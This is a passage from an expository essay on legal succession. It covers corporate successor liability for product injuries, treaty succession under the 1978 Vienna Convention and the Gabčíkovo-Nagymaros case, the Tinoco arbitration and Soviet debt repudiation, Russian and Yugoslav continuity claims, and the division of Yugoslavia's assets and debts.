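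Uncertainty makes a break-up more likely. If the true chance is 4% but a nervous buyer assumes it is 9%, the offer falls to $55 million and the owner sells the pieces instead. Buyers are understandably nervous in the cases Roe (1984) considers in *Bankruptcy and Mass Tort*, such as asbestos and the drug DES, where the claims might exceed the value of the whole company.

However, the example depends on a buyer with $500 million to lose. A buyer could instead set up a new company that owns only this business. In the 10% case, the new company could lose only the $100 million business. The expected loss would be $10 million, so its parent could pay up to $90 million, more than the $60 million the pieces would bring. The business would survive, and if the claims arose, the claimants would share about $100 million, or 20 cents for each dollar owed. An owner who didn't need to retire could get much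 the same result by keeping the company, which would also be worth about $90 million.

Buyers often do use a new company. Lighting Maintenance set one up to make Alad's ladders, and the private-equity firm in the Nello case set up two. The danger of break-ups is therefore smaller than the first calculation suggests, and it is greatest where a buyer needs to absorb the factory into its own operations. But this practice also weakens the case for successor liability, because a thinly funded buyer takes $10 million off the price instead of $50 million, so the seller bears only a fifth of the expected harm.

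### Insurance and reserves

Another approach is to make the seller provide for future claims before it dissolves. Dissolution would trigger this duty no matter who bought which assets, so the seller could no longer avoid it by selling the business in pieces.

One way to do this is to require insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman put insurers' overheads at roughly a quarter of premiums, so insuring against $50 million of expected claims would cost about $67 million. An owner who sold the business whole for $100 million would keep $33 million. Selling it in pieces would not raise enough to pay the premium. If the insurer could inspect the products and their accident record, it would charge less for safer ones, so the owner would have had a reason to make them safer years earlier.

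An insurer might not offer a $500 million policy lasting thirty years, which would be very different from the roughly 350,000 policies Aetna sold to ordinary businesses in 1990. An Aetna underwriter told Hansmann and Kraakman that a third of those policies had limits of about $300,000 per accident, a third about $500,000 and a third about $1 million. Only about 2.5% of the firms had $5 million or more of extra cover. The owner could also avoid the requirement by never formally dissolving the old company, which might sit empty for years as the old Nello did.

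A cash reserve needs no insurer, but the right amount is hard to choose. In the 10% case, a reserve that covered the claims in full would be $500 million, five times the value of the business. A $50 million reserve would cover a tenth of the claims if they arose, and would sit unused nine times out of ten.

Shavell raised a similar objection to requiring firms to hold minimum assets. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in a bad accident but only $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that could easily pay the average cost. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) returns to the choice between these two policies. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and to weaken care when they cannot, and either policy may keep out businesses that ought to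 operate.

### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman would instead let injured people collect whatever the company could not pay from its shareholders, in proportion to each shareholder's stake. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the company could cover, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million, even if the other owners had no money. Joint and several liability could make that investor pay all $200 million, so people would be much more reluctant to buy shares.

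The proposal also has to specify which shareholders would owe the money, since shares change hands every day. Liability would fall on the people holding shares at the earliest of three moments: when the claims are filed, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its liabilities. Because of the third, an owner who sold a business and dissolved the company would still owe for its old products, whether the business went to one buyer or to fifty. Courts would no longer need successor liability for injuries, and a buyer would owe only what it had agreed to owe.

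This solves the break-up problem, but only if the former owners have money when the claims arrive. In the 10% case, an owner who had kept the $100 million could pay a fifth of the claims. After thirty years the owner may have spent the money, given it away or died. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that some owners would arrange their property to protect it in a personal bankruptcy, or sell the company to somebody with few other assets. Claimants against a listed company would also have to collect from thousands of people in different states and countries. Limited liability remains the general rule in the United States, so the proposal has not displaced the doctrines it was meant to replace.

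A more modest reform would allow claims against former shareholders for longer than the existing three to five years, and still cap their liability at what they received. It would have helped little with Hamburg's battery casings, which the government found 26 years after Price sold his business.

### Leaving it to legislatures

Michael Green argued in a 1986 article, which Carlson cites, that legislation would protect people injured by products better than judge-made successor rules would. Matheson also proposes a statutory solution. A legislature, unlike a court, can set up an insurance fund and end successor liability on the same day. It can also apply a new rule only to later sales, which addresses the complaint that the new Alad had agreed its price nine years before the court made it liable.

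But a legislature may use that power to help buyers. Texas has abolished the de facto merger and mere continuation exceptions by statute, according to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, and the Alaska bill would also have narrowed liability. Buyers and sellers know these laws affect them and can hire lobbyists, while people who will be hurt by a ladder ten years from now don't yet know they have a reason to. One state's law also addresses only part of the problem when products are sold across the country.

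### What the evidence can show

There is little evidence on how much successor liability lowers prices or how often it leads to break-ups. Alaska's Supreme Court was reassured by the lack of evidence of extra liquidations, but that proves little if nobody had counted them carefully. Even on the larger subject of limited liability, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, published by FindLaw, describes the evidence as "extremely limited" because a country usually has one liability system, which leaves researchers with little to compare.

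The best evidence is indirect. Hansmann and Kraakman report a study by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), which found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed much of this to a wish to avoid liability. Both sides of the argument rely on the premise that owners reorganize businesses to escape future injury claims, and the study supports it. But the study does not show how owners respond to successor liability in particular, or separate independent firms from subsidiaries of larger ones.

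Lawyers' accounts of deals suggest that asset sales help buyers avoid liability, but they don't establish why buyers choose them. Foley & Lardner calls the direct purchase of assets perhaps the most effective structure for limiting a buyer's exposure to mass injury claims. The popularity of asset sales does not prove that buyers use them for this purpose. Hamilton recalled that most of the deals he worked on in the late 1950s and early 1960s were already asset sales, when strict liability for defective products was virtually unknown, so buyers evidently had other reasons for choosing them.

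Since American states have different successor rules, a researcher could compare the prices of similar businesses before and after one state changed its rule. But an Alabama sawmill maker can face a lawsuit in New York, as *Semenetz* showed, so the price of the business depends partly on the law of every state where people use its sawmills.

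## The 1978 Vienna Convention and the Danube dams: which treaties bind a new state

Nobody buys a state that breaks up, so nobody can negotiate a lower price to account for the treaty obligations they would inherit. Yet other states may have built dams or opened air routes in reliance on treaties with the old state. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to dam the Danube. Czechoslovakia split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia on 1 January 1993, and Hungary argued that the treaty had ended when Czechoslovakia did.

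Lawyers have long had two general principles for deciding which treaties bind a new state. Under universal succession, the state takes on all its predecessor's treaties, much as the survivor of a statutory merger takes on all the debts of the company it absorbs. Under the clean slate, it takes on only those it chooses. Zimmermann and Devaney (2019), in *State Succession in Treaties*, consider neither principle workable in every case. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties* (1978), the main attempt to write down the rules, uses both.

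### One convention, two rules

A coup or revolution isn't a state succession, because the same state is still responsible for the territory. When there is a succession, the rule for which treaties bind the successor depends mostly on how the succession came about.

| What happens | Effect on treaties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Territory passes from one existing state to another | The old state's treaties stop applying there and the new state's treaties start | 15 |
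| A colony becomes independent | None carries over automatically; the new state may join multilateral treaties by notice and keep bilateral ones by agreement | 16, 17, 24 |
| Two states unite | Each one's treaties continue, normally only in the territory where they already applied | 31 |
| A state dissolves, or part of it separates | Treaties that covered the whole territory continue for every new state | 34 |
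| Any of these | Boundaries and territorial regimes survive | 11, 12 |

Under the "clean slate" rule in Article 16, a "newly independent state" need not keep a treaty just because the treaty applied there before independence. The Convention uses that term for a former colony or other formerly dependent territory.

Article 17 also lets the new state become a party to a multilateral treaty, one with many members, by sending a written notice. The other members can't refuse unless the newcomer would upset the treaty's purpose or workings, or the treaty has so few members that each must approve a new one. Once the notice arrives, the new state counts as a party from the day of independence, although the treaty is treated as suspended between that day and the notice.

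Under article 24, a bilateral treaty continues after independence only if the new state and the other party agree. Suppose a colonial power had given a neighboring country's airline the right to land in the colony. After independence, neither the new state nor the neighbor can insist on that arrangement. But they don't need to sign anything if their conduct shows agreement, for example if both governments keep applying the old landing terms.

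Article 34 sets the opposite rule for states formed when an existing state dissolves or a region separates from it. The old state's treaties, both bilateral and multilateral, bind each new state automatically. A treaty that concerned only one region passes to the new state in that region. The states involved can agree otherwise, and a treaty lapses for a new state if continuing it would defeat its purpose or radically change how it works.

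Articles 11 and 12 apply to every new state, even a former colony. A succession does not change a boundary that a treaty fixed. It also does not affect rights and duties about the use of land or water that "attach" to a territory, such as one country's right to ship goods along another's river. The exception is foreign military bases, which a new state does not have to accept.

Under article 8, an agreement between the old and new states that the old state's treaties will pass to the new one does not bind the other parties to those treaties. Likewise, replacing a party to a contract by novation requires the other party's consent.

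### Why colonies got their own rule

The Convention came out of decolonization. After 1945 dozens of dependent territories became independent, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to codify the law. *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties* (Dumberry, 2015) traces how the two rules emerged. The first four reports by the Commission's rapporteur, Humphrey Waldock, did not clearly separate former colonies from other new states. The distinction appeared in the Commission's first full draft, in 1972.

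The drafters based the clean slate on what former colonies had done, and its supporters defended it on principle. In law, a colony was never part of the ruling state's territory, and its people had a right to self-determination. That right would be worth less if the colonial power's treaties still governed their trade and resources after independence. Slovakia's position was different because it had been part of the state that signed the Danube treaty.

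This explains the rule for multilateral treaties fairly well, but Dumberry objects that it does not explain the rule for bilateral ones. He argues that the Commission chose the clean slate for bilateral treaties because a state that made a deal with one partner had not agreed to deal with a different one. That reason applies whether or not the new state was a colony. A country that signed an extradition treaty with Czechoslovakia might doubt Slovak courts, just as it might doubt the courts of a former colony. If its consent matters in one case, it should matter in the other, but article 34 does not require it.

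### How few states joined

The Convention came into force in November 1996, 18 years after it was adopted, with 15 parties. Verdragenbank's *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, now lists 23 parties, most recently Brazil in 2019. Eleven of them are in the former Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia or Soviet Union. Britain, France, Portugal and Hungary are not parties.

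Zimmermann and Devaney think one main reason few states have ratified the Convention is that its text greatly favors former colonies. That can't be the only reason, because Angola, Niger, Pakistan and Senegal, all former colonies, signed it in 1978 or 1979 and never ratified it. The timing probably mattered too, since most colonies were already independent by 1978 and the Convention does not apply to earlier successions unless the states concerned agree.

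Even wide ratification would have left what the French lawyer Brigitte Stern, whom Dumberry quotes, called a "hidden defect". A new state has not yet joined the Convention when it comes into existence, so the Convention doesn't bind the state it is meant to cover. Article 7 partly fixes this by letting a state that joins later declare that it will apply the Convention to its own creation, in its relations with any state that accepts the declaration. Slovakia and the Czech Republic both made such declarations, and the Czechs accepted Slovakia's. But Hungary could stay out of this arrangement because it was not a party to the Convention.

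Most disputes therefore turn on custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Practice supports some of the Convention's articles much better than others:

- The rule for transfers of territory is among the most settled, and states followed it for Hong Kong, Macau and Walvis Bay.
- The rule for mergers has a single example, Yemen in 1990. East Germany joined West Germany in the same year, but it was absorbed into an existing state, a case the drafters had not provided for, and most of its treaties lapsed.
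- For complete dissolution, Zimmermann and Devaney find that the break-ups of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia "at least somewhat" support automatic continuity.
- Where a region leaves a state that survives, they think practice is too mixed for article 34 to count as custom.

Dumberry finds less support for article 34 in the record after the Cold War. In his view, states decided by negotiation which of their bilateral treaties would continue. Hungary and Slovakia did this by exchanging lists of the treaties each wanted to keep, but they never agreed about the dams.

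### Two dams and a diverted river

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) describes the plan in the 1977 treaty. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold back the Danube and send most of it down a canal in Czechoslovakia to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. A second dam and a smaller station would follow downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary. The two countries would split the costs and the electricity equally and own the main works together. Ships would use the canal instead of the old river channel.

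Work on the dams began in 1978. After intense public criticism of the project in Hungary, the government stopped building at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned that dam for good in October. Czechoslovakia had nearly everything it needed at Gabčíkovo but lacked the water, so it turned to "Variant C", a dam at Čunovo, entirely on its own territory and about 10 kilometers upstream of Dunakiliti. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia dammed the river anyway in October, ten weeks before the country dissolved.

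Hungary and Slovakia took the dispute to the Court together. Hungary first had to show that its announcement in May 1992 had ended the treaty, and it lost by 11 votes to 4. It argued, among other things, that the treaty was tied to a socialist system that had since collapsed. The judges replied that the treaty was about electricity, floods and shipping, and that the political system of 1977 had not been an essential basis for either side's consent. Hungary also could not rely on the diversion of the river, because that happened after the announcement. The judges found that both countries had broken the treaty, but that these breaches had not ended it.

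### Whether the treaty outlived Czechoslovakia

Hungary also argued that, even if its announcement had not ended the treaty, the treaty had lapsed on 31 December 1992 because one of its two parties no longer existed. Hungary said that no rule of international law automatically passes a bilateral treaty to a new state, and that it had never accepted Slovakia as a party to this one.

The agreement that sent the case to court made this position harder to maintain, because in it Hungary had recognized Slovakia as the only successor to the "rights and obligations" relating to the project. Hungary replied that the phrase covered matters such as ownership of the half-finished works, and that it had rejected a Slovak draft that would have mentioned succession to the treaty itself.

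Slovakia conceded that there was no agreement on the point. It relied on article 34, which it said had become customary law, and on article 12, arguing that the treaty attached to the river. Hungary denied both claims and described the treaty as just a joint investment.

The Court ruled for Slovakia by 12 votes to 3, relying only on article 12. It held that article 12 reflected customary law, which neither side had disputed, and declined to decide whether article 34 did. It also held that the 1977 treaty created a territorial regime. The treaty provided for a large, indivisible set of structures on particular stretches of the Danube, and it moved an international shipping lane into a canal, which affected every other country that used the river. The International Law Commission had named treaties on water rights and river navigation as likely examples of treaties that create territorial regimes.

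Article 12 protects the "rights" and "obligations" that a treaty established but does not mention the treaty itself, and the judges admitted that this wording seemed to help Hungary. They explained that the drafters chose it because many treaties that had created territorial regimes were no longer in force. If such a treaty was still in force, they said, the whole treaty would bind the successor.

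That step matters because much of the 1977 treaty looks like a joint investment. A duty to keep a shipping lane open is obviously tied to a place, but a duty to pay half of a construction bill could bind any two partners. The Court's best reason for keeping these duties together is that the parts of the project depended on one another, since the ships needed the canal and the canal needed the dam that filled it. If a treaty's parts were easier to separate, a later court would have good grounds to let the territorial duties survive without the rest.

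The Court also described how closely Slovakia's own government had been involved in the project before independence. Its prime minister had represented the federation in talks with Hungary in April 1991, and the next prime minister told Hungary in a letter that Variant C would go ahead. An American court comparing two companies might have treated this involvement as continuity of management. The judges said it deserved mention but left open whether it had any legal effect.

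### What Slovakia inherited

By 1997 the treaty could not be carried out as written. The power station had been running for almost five years, and both sides had in effect given up the plan to release water mainly at peak hours, which was the reason for a dam at Nagymaros. The Court held Slovakia to the treaty's purposes more than to its construction plans. It did not order anyone to build that dam or to demolish the one at Čunovo. It told the two countries to negotiate in good faith and, unless they agreed otherwise, to run the existing works jointly. Hungary would have to pay its share of the costs.

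Slovakia also inherited responsibility for Czechoslovakia's wrongs. It owed compensation for the diversion of the river in October 1992, before it was independent, and for continuing the diversion afterwards. It could in turn claim for the losses that Hungary had caused Czechoslovakia. The Court based these inherited debts and claims on both countries' statement that Slovakia was the sole successor, although that statement had not settled whether the treaty bound Slovakia. The judges suggested that the two countries cancel their claims against each other.

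Without such an agreement, the law on inherited wrongs is unsettled. In 2025 the International Law Commission had a draft report on the topic and set up a working group, but it postponed the main discussion until its 2026 session. Fedorov's *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* lists the topic on the 2026 agenda. The difficulties included a shortage of state practice from every region and the old disagreement over whether succession is automatic or a new state starts with a clean slate.

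Hungary and Slovakia had another dispute over the river in August 2026, during a severe drought. Hungary asked for more water from Gabčíkovo, and Slovakia's environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, refused, according to the Slovak television report *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (ta3, 2026). He described the existing flow of 400 cubic meters per second as Slovakia's international obligation. The next day, Hungary's foreign minister said Slovakia had promised to maintain that flow and to give Hungary priority for extra water if rain reached Slovakia first, according to Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary*. The figure matches the yearly average in a temporary 1995 agreement, which was due to expire 14 days after the Court's judgment. Neither government still argued that Slovakia owed nothing because Czechoslovakia had made the original deal.

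### Rights that belong to the people

Some lawyers think human rights treaties should also pass automatically, even though they don't concern a particular river or border. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* makes the fullest claim. The Committee supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights such as free speech and fair trials. It holds that these rights belong to the people living in a territory, and that once people have them, the protection "devolves with territory" and survives a change of government, a break-up or a state succession. This would bind former colonies too, despite article 16.

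The argument is well reasoned. The clean slate rule protects a people's right to govern itself, and that people seems to gain nothing when its new government is free to jail critics without trial. The individuals who hold the rights also had no chance to bargain over the succession. Chief Judge Coffin reasoned similarly in *Cyr* when he held that a contract between the buyer and seller of a business could not take away the rights of people injured by the business's ovens.

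One objection is that the Committee's authority comes from the Covenant, so it can interpret the text for states that have joined, but it is less clear why its opinion should decide who has joined. Zimmermann and Devaney also report that new states have not uniformly accepted automatic succession, and consider it "somewhat doubtful" that a customary rule exists. The International Court of Justice avoided the question in the cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought under the Genocide Convention.

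Giving rights to individuals is also too broad a reason for treaties to pass automatically, because it would cover investment treaties, which let foreign investors bring claims against a government. Some lawyers have argued for automatic succession to investment treaties on that ground, but states have preferred to negotiate over each one. A better reason for treating human rights treaties differently is that the people they protect cannot easily leave or insist on other terms, while an investor often can.

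Under article 5, a new state still owes any duty that exists in general international law apart from the treaty, so whether it inherits the treaty matters less than it might seem. For example, no state may commit genocide, whatever it has signed. The treaty adds a way to enforce the duty, such as a committee that examines complaints or a court with power to hear the case. If a state breaks up in a war and the new state joins the treaty only two years later, people whose rights were violated in those two years may have no committee or court that can hear their claims.

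### Consent against reliance

In comments on the draft Convention, published by the United Nations, the Belgian government derived continuity from *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that agreements must be kept, and the clean slate from self-determination. The argument for continuity is incomplete, because everyone accepts that states must keep their own agreements, and the dispute is over whether a new state should be treated as having made its predecessor's.

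A better argument for continuity is that other countries have already acted in reliance on the treaties. By 1992 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had spent heavily on the dams for more than a decade, and what they had built remained after the federation dissolved. If every treaty lapsed when a state broke up, airlines, courts and shippers in many countries would suddenly lose the legal rules they depend on because of an event they could not prevent. Another concern in corporate law is that owners will reorganize a company to escape its debts, as creditors accused Georgia-Pacific of doing. That concern matters less here because states very rarely dissolve to escape a treaty.

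The clean slate is most persuasive where the people who would be bound had no part in making the promise. A colonial power could sign away a colony's mining rights or trade on terms that suited itself, and holding the colony to those terms after independence would extend the colonial government's control. In bilateral treaties, requiring consent also protects the other party. Hungary had chosen Czechoslovakia as its partner, and Slovakia had two-thirds fewer people.

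States have found a workable compromise in provisional application. Under articles 27 and 28, a former colony and its treaty partners can keep applying a treaty while they decide its future. Either side can normally stop with twelve months' notice. According to Zimmermann and Devaney, most of the few dependent territories that became independent after 1978 claimed a right to do something similar. This protects those who rely on the treaty for long enough to replace it, without binding the new state permanently.

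South Sudan, which separated from Sudan in 2011, shows how poorly the Convention's categories can fit. It had been a region of Sudan, not a colony, so article 34 would have passed on to it every treaty that covered the whole of Sudan. Yet much of its population had fought long civil wars against the government that made those treaties, and had about as much reason as a former colony to object that they had not been consulted. Sudan signed the Convention in 1978 but never ratified it, and South Sudan has not joined. Zimmermann and Devaney count South Sudan's practice among the evidence against treating article 34 as customary law for separations. South Sudan also joined the World Bank's center for investment disputes as a new member, in line with the usual rule that a breakaway state does not inherit membership in international organizations.

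A foreign company with a factory in the south could therefore have been protected by its home state's treaty with Sudan on 8 July 2011 and unsure the next day whether it still was. Under article 34, the treaty would continue. In Dumberry's view, it would continue only if South Sudan and the company's home state agreed, and most practice on investment treaties supports that view. South Sudan's borders with its other neighbors that were set by treaty needed no such agreement, because they survived the separation under article 11.

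## Russia, Yugoslavia and Costa Rica: same state, new state or only a new government

Slovakia was plainly a new state, so Hungary could only dispute what Slovakia had inherited. In other cases, governments disagree about whether there is a new state. A state that has only changed its government still owes everything it owed before, like a company whose shares have changed hands. Costa Rica tried to avoid that result after a dictator fell in 1919.

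### Tinoco's contracts

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and brought in a new constitution. He resigned and left for Europe in August 1919, and his government fell the next month. His successors restored the constitution of 1871. In August 1920 their Congress passed the Law of Nullities, which cancelled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco, along with an issue of banknotes.

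Britain objected on behalf of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 of the cancelled 1,000-colón notes. A British-owned company had lost the right to look for oil in about half the country. The two governments sent the dispute to William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States.

*Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), Taft's award in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, starts from the principle that a state stays bound by the promises of governments that no longer exist. Costa Rica therefore had to show that Tinoco had never headed a government. Taft found that he had, because for two years the courts sat, the legislature passed laws, and nobody else in Costa Rica claimed to govern.

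Costa Rica replied that Tinoco had taken power in breach of the 1871 constitution. Taft rejected this argument because every revolution breaks the constitution it overthrows, so on that test no revolution could produce a government. Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never recognized Tinoco. Twenty states had, but the United States refused, and Britain, France and Italy followed its lead. Taft treated recognition as evidence of who controls a country. The Americans had refused because Tinoco took power illegally, not because they doubted that he held it, so their refusal was weak evidence that he lacked control. Britain's refusal also did not bar its claim, because Costa Rica had not relied on that refusal in a way that would make the claim unfair.

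The rule protects foreigners, who have to deal with whoever runs the ports and the courts, but the people who lived under the usurper may have to repay what he borrowed. Taft limited that burden by asking whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government.

### Why the bank still lost

In July 1919, when the regime was close to collapse, the finance minister deposited a million colones in improvised notes with the Royal Bank. Taft inferred from the accounts that the deposit became a credit of $200,000, which the bank paid out in two checks on 2 August. One check, for $100,000, covered Tinoco's "expenses of representation" on his coming trip abroad. The other paid his brother José Joaquín $100,000 for four years' salary and expenses in advance as minister to Italy. A bank agent testified that people already knew the Tinocos were leaving.

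Taft held that the bank had to prove it had supplied money for the government's legitimate use. The bank had knowingly paid for two men's exile instead, so the state owed it nothing.

The bank did recover a $100,000 mortgage. José Joaquín died in street violence eight days after the payment, and Costa Rica sued his estate and obtained the mortgage on two of his properties. Taft ordered Costa Rica to transfer it to the bank, because the country could not reject the debt and also keep what it had recovered from the man who received the money.

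The oil company lost completely. Its contract exempted it from most future taxes for fifty years, but Tinoco's own constitution required the two chambers of Congress to decide on taxes in a joint sitting, and only one had approved the deal. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company for the same reason. Because the contract had been void from the start, the restored government inherited no obligation under it.

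### The tsar's debts

Soviet Russia had gone much further than Costa Rica, annulling all the foreign loans of the tsar's governments by a decree of 3 February 1918. Many of these loans were owed to small savers in France. By Taft's reasoning the debts survived, because Russia had changed its government but still existed as a state. At a conference in Genoa in 1922, Soviet delegates argued that a government born of revolution doesn't have to honor the obligations of the one it overthrew, and reminded the French that their own revolutionaries had done the same.

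Their better argument was that lenders had been warned. In December 1905 the workers' council in St. Petersburg publicly declared that the people would not repay loans the tsar raised while he was at war with them. The following spring, French and British investors bought a very large Russian loan. Similarly, the United States warned its citizens in February 1917 that it would not support claims arising from business with Tinoco.

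In 1927 the Russian émigré lawyer Alexander Sack described an exception for "odious" debts. Under it, a state need not repay a loan that a despotic government took on against the interests of its people, if the lender knew this. The Royal Bank's payments to the Tinoco brothers fit that description well. The tsar's loans fit it less well, because much of the money built railways that the Soviet government kept using.

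No court settled the matter. Britain reached an agreement with Moscow in 1986 and paid its bondholders from Russian money held in London since the revolution. Russia paid France $400 million in the late 1990s, a small fraction of what the bondholders claimed. Repudiation largely worked, although the legal argument for it was weak.

### Two claims to be the old state

On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. On 21 December eleven of the former republics, including those three, agreed that Russia should continue the Soviet Union's membership of the United Nations, including the permanent seat on the Security Council. President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN three days later, no member objected, and Russia's diplomats took the seat. The UN Charter still lists the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as the holder of that seat.

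Russia thus became a continuing state, the same legal person as before despite its lost territory and new name. Serbia and Montenegro wanted the same status after Yugoslavia's other four republics left. On 27 April 1992 they proclaimed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and announced that it was the old Yugoslavia with fewer members, but the four republics that had left disagreed.

The European Community had set up a commission of five lawyers, chaired by Robert Badinter, to advise on the break-up. *State Succession to Assets and Debts* (Shaw, 2002) explains that the commission concluded Yugoslavia had dissolved in stages. Croatia and Slovenia had become states on 8 October 1991, Macedonia in November and Bosnia the following March. The Federal Republic was the fifth new state rather than a continuation of the old one.

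In September 1992 the Security Council took the same view, and the General Assembly barred the Federal Republic from its work and told it to apply for membership. The Federal Republic refused for eight years. The UN's lawyers added to the confusion by advising that Yugoslavia's membership had neither ended nor been suspended, so the old Yugoslav flag kept flying outside UN headquarters. After the fall of President Slobodan Milošević, the new government applied on 27 October 2000 and became a member five days later.

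### Size, consent and recognition

Russia was the bigger remnant, but two other cases make it doubtful that size decided the matter.

| Claimant | Share of the old state's people | Share of its land | View of the other successors | Result at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1991 | About 51% | About 76% | In favor | Kept the seat |
| Serbia and Montenegro, 1992 | About 44% | About 40% | Against | New member in 2000 |
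| Czech Republic, 1993 | About 66% | About 62% | Agreed with Slovakia that both were new | New member in 1993 |
| Serbia, 2006, after Montenegro left | Over 90% | About 86% | Agreed in advance | Kept the seat |

The Czech Republic had a much larger share of its predecessor's people than Russia did, yet it started as a new state. A large share probably makes a claim to continuity easier to accept, but it isn't enough by itself. Whether the other successors consented fits all four results better. It makes sense that their consent would matter, because they give something up when one state keeps the old state's memberships and has the best claim to its embassies and reserves.

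But consent among the successors cannot be the whole explanation, since the old state's treaties and debts also concern outsiders. Craven (1998) makes this point about German unification in 1990 in *The Problem of State Succession and the Identity of States*. The Germans alone presumably could not decide whether East Germany had joined an existing state or the two Germanies had formed a new one.

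Other governments had strong reasons to accept Russia's claim. They wanted one government to be responsible for the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and a vacant permanent seat on the Security Council would have reopened the debate over who should have one. Belgrade made its claim during the war in Bosnia, for which the Council had imposed sanctions on it. Russia had both consent and recognition, while Belgrade had neither, so these two cases can't show whether consent or recognition mattered more.

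Recognition still mattered more in Yugoslavia's case than Taft had allowed in Costa Rica's. Taft could check who ran Costa Rica, and he used recognition as one piece of evidence. Nobody doubted who ran Belgrade in 1993. The dispute was about whether the state it governed was the one that had joined the UN in 1945, and there was no similar fact to check. Craven reports that when a 1996 UN handbook described the Federal Republic as the "predecessor state" of the other republics, the United States, Germany and Guinea objected, and the UN issued a correction.

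Low-lying island states such as Tuvalu face a related problem, because rising seas could leave them without land. The usual definition of a state requires a territory, a population and a government. In its advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that an established state does "not necessarily" lose its statehood if one of these elements disappears. The judges did not adopt the strong presumption of continued statehood that some governments had asked for, or explain how a state without land would perform its obligations. Recognition may help here too. In a treaty signed in 2023, Australia accepted that Tuvalu's statehood would continue, with its rights and duties, despite sea-level rise.

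### Belgrade at the International Court

Bosnia sued the Federal Republic under the Genocide Convention in 1993. The ICJ could hear the case only if the Federal Republic was a party to that treaty, which the old Yugoslavia had joined. In 1996 the judges found that it was a party, because it had declared on the day it was founded that it would keep the old Yugoslavia's treaty commitments.

Craven objects that the judges overlooked why Belgrade made the declaration, which was part of its claim to be the same state as the old Yugoslavia. The UN had rejected that claim. The objection is fair, though a government that publicly promises to keep a treaty shouldn't escape the promise just because it was wrong about its own status. In 2008 the ICJ gave the ruling a firmer basis. *Separate opinion of President Tomka* recalls that the court held the declaration had the effect of a notice of succession,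 the step by which a new state takes its predecessor's place in a treaty.

After 2000 Belgrade used its defeat at the UN as a legal defense. It argued that because it had joined as a new member that year, it had not been a member in 1996, so the ICJ had lacked jurisdiction over it. It asked the ICJ to revise its 1996 ruling, and the judges refused in 2003. In 2004 they accepted much the same reasoning in eight cases that Belgrade had brought against NATO countries over the 1999 bombing. They held that Belgrade had not been a UN member when it sued, so the ICJ was not open to it.

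Serbia therefore could not sue over the bombing, but Bosnia could still sue Serbia, because the ICJ treated its 1996 ruling in that case as final between the two sides. In 2007 the court held that Serbia had broken the Convention by failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. Finality is a respectable reason for not reopening a case, but the two results are still inconsistent about what kind of state the Federal Republic had been in the 1990s.

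### Dividing what Yugoslavia owed

International law treats a state's debts differently according to what the money was for. Shaw distinguishes local debts, which a city or province borrowed itself, from localized debts, which the central government borrowed for a project in one place. Both normally go with the territory. The hardest category is the national debt, borrowed for the country as a whole. If a region leaves and the old state survives, the old state is presumed to keep the national debt. If the old state dissolves, its successors should divide the debt in "equitable" proportions under a 1983 convention. That convention needed fifteen parties to come into force and had five in 2002.

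Under the presumption, a continuing Yugoslavia would have had the best claim to the embassies and gold, but creditors could also have demanded that it repay the whole national debt. Belgrade's negotiators claimed the assets broadly. At one stage they wanted to exclude from the division property that Serbia and Montenegro had brought into the Yugoslav kingdom after the First World War.

In December 1992, before the five successor states had reached agreement, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) divided Yugoslavia's position in the Fund among them, using percentages that lawyers call the IMF key. The United Nations' *Agreement on Succession Issues* (2001) settled the remaining questions, and Belgrade signed it as one of five equal successors. The five states divided different items in different proportions.

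| | IMF key | Other financial assets | Embassies and consulates, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 36.52% | 38% | 39.5% |
| Croatia | 28.49% | 23% | 23.5% |
| Slovenia | 16.39% | 16% | 14% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Macedonia | 5.40% | 7.5% | 8% |

Compared with the IMF key, the later bargains gave less money to Croatia and more to the two poorest republics. They also show that "equitable" has no fixed formula. Some buildings couldn't be divided, so Bosnia took the London embassy, Croatia the Paris embassy and Slovenia the Washington embassy.

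The agreement assigns debts first by location. If Yugoslavia borrowed abroad for a power station in Slovenia, Slovenia alone owes the money. Only debts that cannot be tied to one successor state in this way need dividing. Under the IMF key, Slovenia would owe $16.39 million of a $100 million debt to the IMF, and Bosnia would owe $13.2 million. If Bosnia failed to pay, the IMF could not collect Bosnia's share from Slovenia.

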